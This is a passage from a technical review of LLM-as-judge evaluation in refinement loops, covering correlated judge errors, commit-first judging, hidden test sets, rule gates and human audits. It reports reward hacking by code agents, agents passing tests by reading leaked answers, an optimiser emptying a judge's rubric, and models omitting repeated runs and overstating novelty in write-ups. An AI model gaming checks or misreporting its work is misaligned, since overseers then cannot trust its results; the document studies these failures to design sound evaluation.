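In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven families as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The study compared the judges with people on fixed items, not on text revised in a refinement loop.

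Kohli borrowed a formula from survey statistics, where interviewing several members of one household gives less information than interviewing strangers. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If nine judges make independent errors, the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0 and they count as nine independent votes. If they make identical errors, φ is 1 and they count as one. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

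Kohli estimated that nine judges of this quality would reach 94% accuracy by majority vote if they erred independently, but the real panel reached 72.0%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those pairs were ambiguous even to people, so the models may occasionally have agreed on a defensible reading. But shared difficulty, measured by disagreement between the human raters, explained only a small part of the gap in accuracy. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

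The best single judge scored 71.8% in the main test, and on two further sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer who knew which judge was best would therefore have little reason to pay for a panel. But finding the best judge requires a set of labelled examples, and it wasn't always the same model. It was Qwen3-32B in the main test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the others. The panel beat its average member, whose accuracy in the main test was about 67.5%, so a small panel is a reasonable hedge for a developer who has no labels.

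Language models also make correlated errors outside judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce a panel's errors but make the remaining errors more similar.

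*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), however, found that checking by a model from another family often helped more than checking by the writer's own model, because models favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own solutions and more useful for checking those from other families.

This is compatible with Kohli's result. Replacing a self-judge with one outside judge removes a bias toward the writer's way of thinking, while adding a sixth or ninth outside judge mostly duplicates earlier judgments. Microsoft has made the first change in its research assistant. The assistant's Critique feature separates writing from evaluation and uses models from several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

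Giving judges a correct answer to compare with seems to help more than adding judges. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested models as markers of exam answers. When the models had the official answer and marking criteria, six judges graded no more reliably than two. Without the answer and criteria, reliability fell sharply and scores rose. Most refinement loops have no official answer, but a judge can sometimes produce a substitute.

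### Making the judge answer first

In commit-first judging, the judge must write down its own answer before using the one it is judging. The submitted answer passes only if the two match, so the judge no longer decides how good the answer looks.

Zhou compared this with a more familiar instruction on a sample of 128 questions. When Qwen3-4B was told to solve the problem itself and reject anything doubtful, but could read the submitted answer first, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to begin with "My answer:" and a number, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the submitted answer was still visible. Telling the judge to think independently evidently didn't stop it from following the submitted answer.

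The method works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge separately makes the same mistake. If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the one it is judging, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the questions the writer got wrong

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems, so the rate could be no higher than about 7%. It was lower still because there are many ways to get a sum wrong and two solvers seldom make the same mistake. The 71.9% under the ordinary instruction was ten times the limit, so Zhou could tell that the judge wasn't solving the problems for itself.

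Hiding the submitted answer from the judge altogether, which Zhou calls blind solving, gave almost the same result. On the full set of 1,319 questions, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou trained a model with the blind solver's verdict as its reward, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This removed the false progress, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

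Part of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. In a later test with Gemma as the writer, the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. Developers who copy the method would also need more compute for that reasoning, since the judge does the whole task again.

A judge that commits to its own answer before seeing the writer's will catch fewer wrong answers on multiple-choice questions than on sums, because there are few wrong options to pick from. Suppose the judge also fails half of the questions that the writer fails, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, as in Kim and colleagues' data. It will then accept 30% of the writer's wrong answers.

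### When the judge can't do the task

A judge that commits to a wrong answer will reject correct work and accept work that repeats its mistake. Zhou saw this in the coding test, where a judge chose among 16 programs for each problem. Committing to an answer first increased the judge-truth gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. For the much stronger Qwen3-8B, it reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227.

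*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. For each task, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 12 batches of eight programs, and the two best programs seeded the next batch. Half of each program's score came from tests available to the loop and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel also ran hidden tests, which did not affect the loop, to measure real quality separately from the score.

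One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The ranges 1–2 and 2–3 should become 1–3, while 1–2 and 3–4 should stay separate. The winning program wrongly merged the second pair into 1–4. Opus 4.8 found the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave the program full marks for it. None of the visible tests exposed the fault.

The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the loop but failed the hidden tests. There were two runs for each kind of judge.

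| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations that it should have rejected. Programs with the same fault matched it and scored well. In one run, the final batch passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's program, but the loop's score was 0.99, so nobody watching only that score could have told the run from a success.

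Gozel proposes testing such a judge before relying on it, by having it attempt the task a few times and checking its answers. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, which would have been a useful warning. It solved the range task in only one of three, so its perfect record as a judge of that task may have depended on committing to a good solution when judging. The more expensive model isn't always the better judge for a particular task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range task every time, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs.

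The experiment is small, and two other tasks showed no gap because the writer nearly always got them right. Gozel also has a possible conflict of interest, as the founder of a new company that assesses automated judges. But the failure with the ordinary judge was almost identical in both runs, and the range task is a routine programming problem.

Developers are unlikely to be using commit-first judging unless they built it themselves. Gozel examined the 24 relevant default judge templates in eight popular evaluation frameworks, and none used it. Nine included an instruction to reason step by step with the answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's test. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a copied typo.

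### Measuring competence before trusting a judge

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, put the link between solving and judging into a formula. They assume that a judge without the correct answer solves the question for itself and checks whether the submitted answer agrees. If it solves a share *c* of questions with *k* possible answers, the chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, with ties counting as half, is

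1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

On questions with four options, a judge that solves 70% of them scores 0.8. A judge that solves 25%, the rate expected from guessing, scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. Zhou's results suggest that ordinary judges often don't solve the question independently, so the formula describes something close to the best case. Errors that the judge shares with the writer lower the score further.

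Claude Sonnet solved 27% of a set of research-level maths questions with five options each. The formula allows a judging score of at most 0.54 on these questions, and the researchers measured 0.49, which means no useful signal. On factual questions, Claude Sonnet solved 57%, and the researchers measured a judging score of 0.74 against a limit of 0.78. Four models from other companies also did about as well as chance when judging maths answers and noticeably better on factual ones.

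A published benchmark score can be a misleading guide to *c*. Sonnet's reported accuracy on a set of graduate science questions was 84%, but that figure excluded questions on which it ran out of tokens before answering. Counting those as failures lowers its accuracy to 63%.

The researchers then let judges decide which changes to keep in a loop that rewrote an agent's instructions, and scored the results against correct answers hidden from the loop. Judges that had failed the competence screen accepted a third of the harmful changes on factual questions and half of them on maths. A judge that had passed the screen accepted none, but it also rejected 44% of the good changes, and the loop's final score was 0.825, compared with 0.875 when the loop kept changes at random. These final scores are rough because each setup had only two or three runs. The screen seems to identify judges that accept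 harmful changes, but passing it doesn't guarantee a better result.

### Writing, design and other work without one answer

Commit-first judging checks whether an answer matches one the judge wrote beforehand, so it doesn't suit essays, which have no single correct version. Two good cover letters for the same job may share hardly a sentence. A judge that rejected any letter different from its own would only be enforcing its preferences. Zhou and Chen, Wei and colleagues both leave open-ended work to future research.

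A judge could instead commit to requirements. Before reading a shop's revised returns policy, it could list what the policy must state: the deadline, when the period starts, whether the customer needs a receipt, and how the rules differ for faulty goods. It would then look for each item and catch details that a smooth revision had dropped. Zhou suggests committing to a rubric in this way, but no published test seems to show that it reduces false approvals of writing the way committing to a number does in maths. The judge would also miss whatever the list left out, as happened with the rubrics for medical answers.

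Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ (2026) describes as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, used something similar in the game-building experiments in Anthropic's March 2026 post. Before each stage of coding, the writer and the evaluator agreed on what the finished work had to do. One stage had 27 criteria, which the evaluator tested by clicking through the running program. It could then report test results rather than an impression, but the criteria weren't independent of the writer, which had proposed them.

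Even with a separate evaluator, the early results were poor. The evaluator would find a real fault, rate it as minor and approve the work. It also tended to test the obvious features and miss faults in the less obvious ones. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments that a person would have made differently and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. In the design experiments, worked examples with detailed scores helped keep the evaluator's scoring consistent.

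The wording of the criteria also had side effects. A phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs toward a similar look. So even a separate evaluator depends on a person to notice what needs correcting.

### Comparing the final version with the first draft

For work without a single right answer, the most practical use of an independent judge is to compare where the loop started with where it finished. A judge that sees only neighbouring versions can approve every small loss. A workable procedure is:

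1. Save every first draft, and decide before running the loop which tasks to check.
2. Choose a judge from a different family from both the writer and the in-loop judge. Try it first on a few pairs where the better version is known, such as a sound document and a copy with an important detail removed.
3. In a new session, give the judge the original request, any source material, and the two versions labelled A and B in random order. Remove scores, round numbers and notes about changes, since a comment such as "fixed after review" reveals which version is later.
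4. Ask which version meets the request better, and allow a tie. Repeat the question in another new session with the order reversed. If the choice changes with the order, record a tie.
5. Count the results over all the tasks, and keep them out of the loop.

The neutral labels, reversed order and direct comparison guard against known weaknesses of model judges. Without the source material, a judge can't detect that a revision has changed a figure.

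The last step is the easiest to get wrong. If a developer uses the verdicts to choose among revisions, or keeps adjusting the loop until the final versions win, the outside judge becomes part of the loop. Zhou's panel is an example of what can happen then. Any change made in response to the verdicts needs to be tested on a new set of tasks.

The number of tasks also matters. Suppose a developer checks 50 tasks and the judge records ten ties. If the loop makes no difference, the final version will win about 20 of the other 40 by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, 27 or more wins would be evidence that the loop helps, and 13 or fewer would be evidence that it harms. A loop that improves half its outputs and damages the other half would also win about 20, so the developer should read some of the pairs the final version lost as well as count them.

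The final version may beat the first draft and still be worse than one in the middle, as in some of Rajasekaran's design experiments. Where that is likely, a developer can also compare the last round with an earlier one, such as the second, chosen before seeing the results. Recording the length of each version also helps, because a final version that has doubled in length may win mainly because the judge favors longer text.

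Researchers have tested these precautions separately, but apparently not the whole procedure together. A result favoring the first drafts would also deserve more trust than one favoring the final versions. A refinement loop selects text that a model rates highly, and that advantage partly carries over to models from other families, so the comparison is biased toward the final version. If an outside judge still picks the first drafts, the loop is probably doing harm. If it picks the final versions, they may be better, or the loop may just be producing text that language models rate highly.

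## Hidden tests, held-out cases and mechanical checks

When a program scores an answer by comparing it with a known result, good prose doesn't raise the score, as it can even with outside judges. But if the refinement loop has access to the tests, it can end up passing those cases without getting better at the task. Developers therefore use held-out checks, which are test cases or labels that they keep out of the loop and use only to audit it.

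### How a held-out check works

Suppose a company's lawyers have marked 100 contract clauses as acceptable or not, and a loop keeps rewriting the instructions for a model that reviews such clauses. Before the first round, a developer sets aside 20 clauses at random. The loop uses the other 80 to find mistakes and score its rewrites. After each round, a separate program runs the latest instructions on the 20 hidden clauses and records how many the model gets right.

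*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 field report by Vansh Wahi, describes a strict version of this in loops that rewrote the instructions of working business agents. The system splits the cases once, at the start. The models that diagnose failures, draft rewrites and review them have no access to the hidden cases, their answers or the business agent's attempts at them. Even the coordinating agent receives only the overall pass rate on the hidden cases, because a list of which ones failed would make it possible to write rules for them.

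Hiding the test cases isn't enough if the in-loop judge also scores them. In one of Wahi's loops, wording that suited the judge raised the share of explanations it accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding problems. The same wording would probably have raised acceptance on hidden cases too.

Wrong labels can also affect both sets. A data-loading error marked some contracts that lacked required tax clauses as acceptable, so the loop deleted the agent's correct tax instructions. Hidden cases with the same error would have made the deletion look like an improvement. The reversible edits in DELEGATE-52 avoid this problem because the original document serves as the answer.

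### The warning rule

Wahi's system gives a warning in round *k* if the loop has improved on the cases it can see but not on the hidden ones:

visible score(k) > visible score(k − 1) and hidden score(k) ≤ hidden score(k − 1)

These invented pass rates show how the rule works:

| Round | Visible cases | Hidden cases | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | |
| 2 | 68% | 66% | No |
| 3 | 75% | 66% | Yes |
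| 4 | 81% | 64% | Yes |
| 5 | 86% | 65% | No |

Round 5 triggers no warning because the hidden score rose by a point, even though the gap between the two scores has grown to 21 points. A developer should therefore also track the gap since the first round.

With few hidden cases, the rule also gives many false alarms. Suppose a rewrite fixes one case in 20 and breaks none. The chance that it fixes none of 8 hidden cases is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the rule would usually give a warning after a real improvement. With 100 hidden cases, the chance is below 1%.

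Most of Wahi's ten suites had fewer than 20 cases, too few for the system to set any aside. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim of general improvement. But the 10.5-point gain amounts to only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

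### Why hidden cases wear out

If a developer uses the hidden score to choose a version, the hidden cases become part of the selection process and the winner's curse applies to them too. Suppose 20 versions would each pass 70% of cases in the long run. If their scores on 100 hidden cases vary independently, the highest score will average about 79%, even though no model has seen a hidden case.

Even a bare "accept" or "reject" reveals something about the hidden cases, because the loop builds on the changes that passed. After *k* such replies, it could have arrived at any of 2ᵏ versions, and luck could have favoured any of them. A standard worst-case limit on how far the hidden score overstates true performance is

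margin = √((k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where *n* is the number of hidden cases and δ is the accepted risk of a larger overstatement. With 100 cases and a 5% risk, the margin is 12 points for a version chosen without the hidden set and 22 points after ten replies. It would take about 330 cases to keep the margin at 12 points. If the loop instead received the exact score each round, with 101 possible values, the margin would be about 50 points and the guarantee would be almost worthless.

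*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed letting analysts query a hidden set only through an algorithm, which limits what they can learn about it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) adapts this approach to self-improving agents. Its method returns only decisions and divides the permitted risk of error among all possible sequences of decisions.

In practice, reusing a test set often does less harm than it could in the worst case. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions in which entrants could repeatedly see their scores on one test set. Final rankings on a separate set showed little sign of overfitting. But *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that GEPA, a method for rewriting an agent's instructions, made strong gains on its original tasks, and that these gains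 carried over poorly to tasks added later.

Public tests also become less reliable when they leak into training data. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rejected a popular coding benchmark because of leaks and faulty tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

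### A hidden test that can reject changes

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents write their own tests. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, spent ten rounds improving programs that played five Atari games. A hidden evaluation then ran the programs under changed conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous move.

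In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than choosing moves at random. In one run of the game Breakout, the real score fell from 17.6 to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the agent's tests passed almost every time. Because the researchers recorded both measures, the results show directly that quality fell and that the loop's judge, here a faulty set of tests rather than a model's opinion, did not detect it.

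Guo and colleagues then added a gate that compared each new program with the current one on hidden games and restored the old program if the new one was clearly worse. The agent saw only whether its change had been accepted. All six models tested with the gate on Breakout did better than they did without it. Showing the agent the gate's scores lowered the average result for five of the models and left the sixth unchanged. However, each model had only three runs, and the results varied widely.

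Keeping the old program when a test rejected the new one may have mattered more than hiding the test games. When four models each made the same number of proposals, the average Breakout score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with one that used hidden games, so the agent's own tests were enough for most of the gain.

The hidden gate also made mistakes. It accepted one program whose score on the hidden games rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Guo and colleagues could measure such mistakes because they kept the final evaluation separate from the gate. The gate also allowed small losses so that programs wouldn't be rejected because of noise. If a gate allows a 5% loss each time, ten accepted changes could leave about 60% of the original performance.

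### How an emptied rubric won

In an early version of one of Wahi's loops, an optimiser rewrote the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The loop kept whichever instructions brought the judge's ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the software that read its replies filled in a 3 for every missing rating.

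The judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the empty rubric. This can happen because a middling rating is rarely far off. If the reference ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and a lenient judge gives 4, 4 and 5, its average error is 1.33 points. Rating everything 3 would reduce it to 0.67. A person found the problem during an audit. A hidden set would probably not have helped, because the same software would have filled in 3s there too.

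Agents reviewing commercial contracts passed all 47 test cases, but their working folders contained the expected answers. When the developers removed the answers and the agents' access to files, the pass rate fell to 68.1%. On six suites, agents scored 100% with access to the answers and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it.

### Rules that outrank the judge

Wahi's remedy is to let a language model advise on changes but not make the final decision. One model drafts a rewrite and another reviews it, and neither can put it into use. Before the review, a program checks four things:

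- The rewrite adds no more than one example.
- It makes no more than two edits to the instructions, or five if another model has identified a need for restructuring.
- It doesn't tell the agent to open files, search the web or run commands.
- The instructions still load correctly, and the required output format hasn't changed.

If the program rejects a rewrite, the reviewer can't overrule it. If both approve, the system runs the new instructions on the visible cases and restores the old instructions if the pass rate has dropped. The rule checks take almost no compute. In the one run with complete token records, the models used about 15,000 tokens to propose and review changes, compared with about 45 million to run the tests.

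Wahi counts 13 automatic rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a rewrite that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a model can't reliably predict a rewrite's effect by reading it. However, the count also includes the emptied rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that the loop promoted it and a person caught it. Two more rejections may have happened because the rules conflicted, since the optimiser's own guidelines allowed up to three new examples.

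This evidence has other limits besides the small suites. The pass rates come from single runs, and every agent and judge belonged to one model family. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories used to test the code judge. A model tuned to match their scores rated the other 39, so the reported errors mostly measure how closely the judge agrees with another model.

### Cases that no honest system can pass

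A badly written test case exposed the false perfect score. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious breach of policy. No sensible review would report this, but the agents with access to the answers did.

Wahi now recommends planting such a case in every suite. An honest agent can pass at most 46 of 47 cases, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can expose leaked answers even if nobody knows how they leaked. The case should stay out of the loop's feedback, or the loop may try to "fix" the agent's correct response to it.

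A planted case can't detect an agent that copies only some of the answers and happens to fail that case. It also doesn't determine how to score a run once cheating is found. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it scored such runs.

### Code agents on visible and hidden tasks

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how often gains on visible tests carried over to hidden tests. Agents had 100 steps to improve code, and programs rather than a model judge computed both the visible and hidden scores.

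In 43 tasks, the agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast each kernel ran on its own, while the hidden test measured how fast a whole model trained with it. In another ten tasks, they improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing, and could see only some of the test cases. The table shows how often the visible score improved but the hidden score didn't.

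| Model | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The overall rates, including runs in which the agents also criticised their own progress, were 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for algorithms. The gap between the share of kernel tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a hidden one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

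The researchers call all these cases reward hacking, but some may be honest work that made no practical difference. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, which measurement noise could hide. The figures also combine runs where real performance stalled with runs where it fell.

Asking agents to check their own work for reward hacking gave inconsistent results. On kernel tasks, the reward hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of triggering a review, but it didn't fall when the chance was 10% or 20%. On algorithm tasks, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% when agents reviewed their work after every new best score.

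*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same research group, had agents build 30 larger systems, including databases and compilers. The visible tests mostly checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features that the instructions already required. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. Deliberate exploits were rare. Some of the gap may reflect harder hidden tests, since even an honest programmer finds it harder to make features work together.

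Stronger models had smaller gaps, and showing agents some of the combined tests helped on certain tasks. The gap for a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a C compiler grew by 25 points. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking fell over successive generations of self-improving agents on 38 hidden combinations of kernel and training setting, although the score used to select the agents didn't measure reward hacking.

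### When the judge becomes part of the system

Developers often justify using a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that this evidence is no longer valid once developers build such judges into the systems the judges score. Dietz discusses search engines and systems that write answers from the documents they find, but the argument applies equally to refinement loops.

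Suppose a model judge ranks ten search systems in the same order as human raters do. The comparison is fair because none of the systems uses a model judge. Developers then add the judge to their systems to choose which documents to show first. Human raters may confirm that the results improve. But when the same judge scores the new systems, its scores partly measure how closely they match its own rankings. Its earlier agreement with human raters doesn't show how well it can rank the new systems.

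In an extreme example from Dietz, the top 20 results from one search method define which documents are relevant, so that method gets a perfect score whether or not it is any good. Dietz also expects a judge to get worse at telling the best systems apart as more of them satisfy everything it checks.

Using several judges or varying their prompts offers limited protection, because developers can build the same techniques into their systems. Dietz therefore recommends checking the judge against new human ratings of current systems in every development cycle. This short position paper reports no experiment and doesn't estimate how quickly the judge's agreement with human raters declines. In a refinement loop, though, the problem can start in the first round, because every surviving draft has already satisfied the judge.

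### When agents report their own results

An agent's account of its work can also be misleading even when the measurements are sound. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

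After adjusting for training time, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky result. Their working notes showed that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were.

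Requiring a full log of every run and scoring the final method on new runs would expose this kind of inflation, but wouldn't show whether an idea was new. To judge novelty, the researchers had to compare the write-ups with earlier methods and with the models' own reasoning.

This was one research problem, and newer models did better on it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had probably been trained on the human method and partly rebuilt it without attribution. It still didn't match the original result.

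### What nobody wrote a test for

Even a large test suite can leave out a whole requirement. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so it could not have exposed this fault.

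Tests are even harder to write for qualities that have no exact definition. A program can check that a shop's returns policy still gives the deadline and mentions the receipt, but not whether a worried customer will find the answer quickly. A personal essay can keep every fact and stay within its word limit but no longer sound like its author. A business report can have accurate figures but recommend something that anyone who knew the company would reject. If a loop accepts any revision that passes the tests, these qualities can decline while every test still passes.

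High benchmark scores don't guarantee them either. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models attempted some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and research planning, and Epoch assessed the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none of the six met the standard for an employee.

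## Human review as a check on the loop

People can judge qualities that nobody can write a test for. But a reviewer who knows which version is newer may expect it to be better, and a reviewer in a hurry may approve anything that reads smoothly, so a developer needs a review process that guards against these biases. People also can't check every draft, so the developer needs a way to draw conclusions about thousands of drafts from a few hundred ratings.

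### Designing a blind review

Suppose a company uses a loop to revise 2,000 replies to customer complaints, and the in-loop judge scores every first and final draft out of ten. To check these scores, the company picks 100 complaints at random and asks people to score both drafts of each reply. A manager might instead choose unusually difficult cases, on which the judge makes different mistakes.

The raters shouldn't know which round a draft came from, so the company removes any clues and shuffles all 200 drafts together. Like Pan and colleagues in their essay experiment, it also gives no rater two versions of the same piece.

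The raters use the same rubric as the judge, because otherwise a gap between the scores could simply mean that they were scoring different things. But a rubric can leave out something important, as the rubrics for medical answers did, so it is worth asking the raters for an overall opinion before they see the rubric.

Three people score each draft independently, which cuts the random variation in the average by about 42% compared with a single rating. The company can first screen the raters with a few drafts of known quality, as Pan and colleagues did. At the $25 an hour they paid, 600 ten-minute ratings would cost $2,500.

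The company should also report how well the raters agreed. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters label drafts acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 80% of them, when chance alone would give 50% agreement, kappa is 0.6. A low kappa may mean that the rubric is vague, the raters are careless, or people want different things from a reply. In the last case, a single average would hide the disagreement.

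### Correcting the judge's scores with a small audit

The judge's average is 6.8 for first drafts and 8.4 for final drafts. On the audited replies, people score the first drafts 0.3 points higher than the judge does and the final drafts 1.5 points lower. The company can apply these differences to the averages for all 2,000 replies:

| | First drafts | Final drafts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 6.8 | 8.4 | +1.6 |
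| Average human score minus judge's score | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Corrected average | 7.1 | 6.9 | −0.2 |

The reported gain of 1.6 points becomes a loss of 0.2. The correction has its own uncertainty, because a different 100 complaints would have given slightly different results. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.42

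The true change is therefore probably between a loss of 0.6 points and a gain of 0.2. That rules out the gain the judge reported, but it doesn't show that the loop made the replies worse. The company would have to audit about 880 first drafts and 880 final drafts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of 0.2 points. These calculations treat the errors on first and final drafts as independent and ignore the much smaller uncertainty in the judge's averages.

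This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific data supplemented with a model's predictions, in fields such as astronomy and census analysis. It requires no assumptions about how the model makes mistakes. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to models that judge search results, including in a test on a live system.

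The company has to audit both first and final drafts. If it had audited only the first drafts and added 0.3 points to both averages, the gain would still have been 1.6. The judge is likely to overrate final drafts more than first drafts, because the loop has been selecting text that this judge scores highly.

Sharing one audit between two sets of work can reverse a result. Fiedler (2026) found this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* when comparing two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones moderately well for one model and hardly at all for the other. In one comparison, a shared correction made the more accurate model look worse, and the interval for the difference excluded the true value.

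### Judges that only accept or reject

When a judge gives a verdict instead of a score, a developer can also work backwards from its error rates:

accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to model judges. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also estimates a judge's error rates from a small human-labelled sample and uses them to test whether a system meets a required standard.

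The formula is unreliable when the judge is poor. The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of right ones. If it passes 91.2% of all answers, the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 20%. But if the audit had put the false-positive rate at 88% instead of 90%, the formula would have given 40%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates than this formula in large samples.

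### Why good agreement isn't enough

Researchers often check a judge against a small set of human ratings, report good agreement, and then use the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses real data to show how this can go wrong. Six models scored 860 essays by students learning English, and Arawjo averaged the models' scores. Agreement with trained human raters on a sample of 120 essays was 0.66 on a version of kappa, a level researchers conventionally call "substantial".

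The models' scores showed a highly significant difference in quality between essay topics, but the human raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The models had slightly overrated one topic and underrated another, and with hundreds of essays even a small bias can look like a real effect. Arawjo applied prediction-powered inference with 30 human-rated essays per topic and repeated this with 300 random samples. The false finding remained in only 3.7% of them.

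In simulations with five-point scores, false findings were most common when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error gives precise averages, so a small consistent bias is more likely to produce a false finding.

The correction can also reveal a gain that the judge's scores do not show. In a simulated example, scores from a judge that favoured length showed no benefit from instructions to write more plainly, while the corrected scores showed an improvement of 1.4 points out of 25.

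A better judge makes each human rating go further. Arawjo gives this estimate of the number of human ratings that an audit is worth:

effective ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

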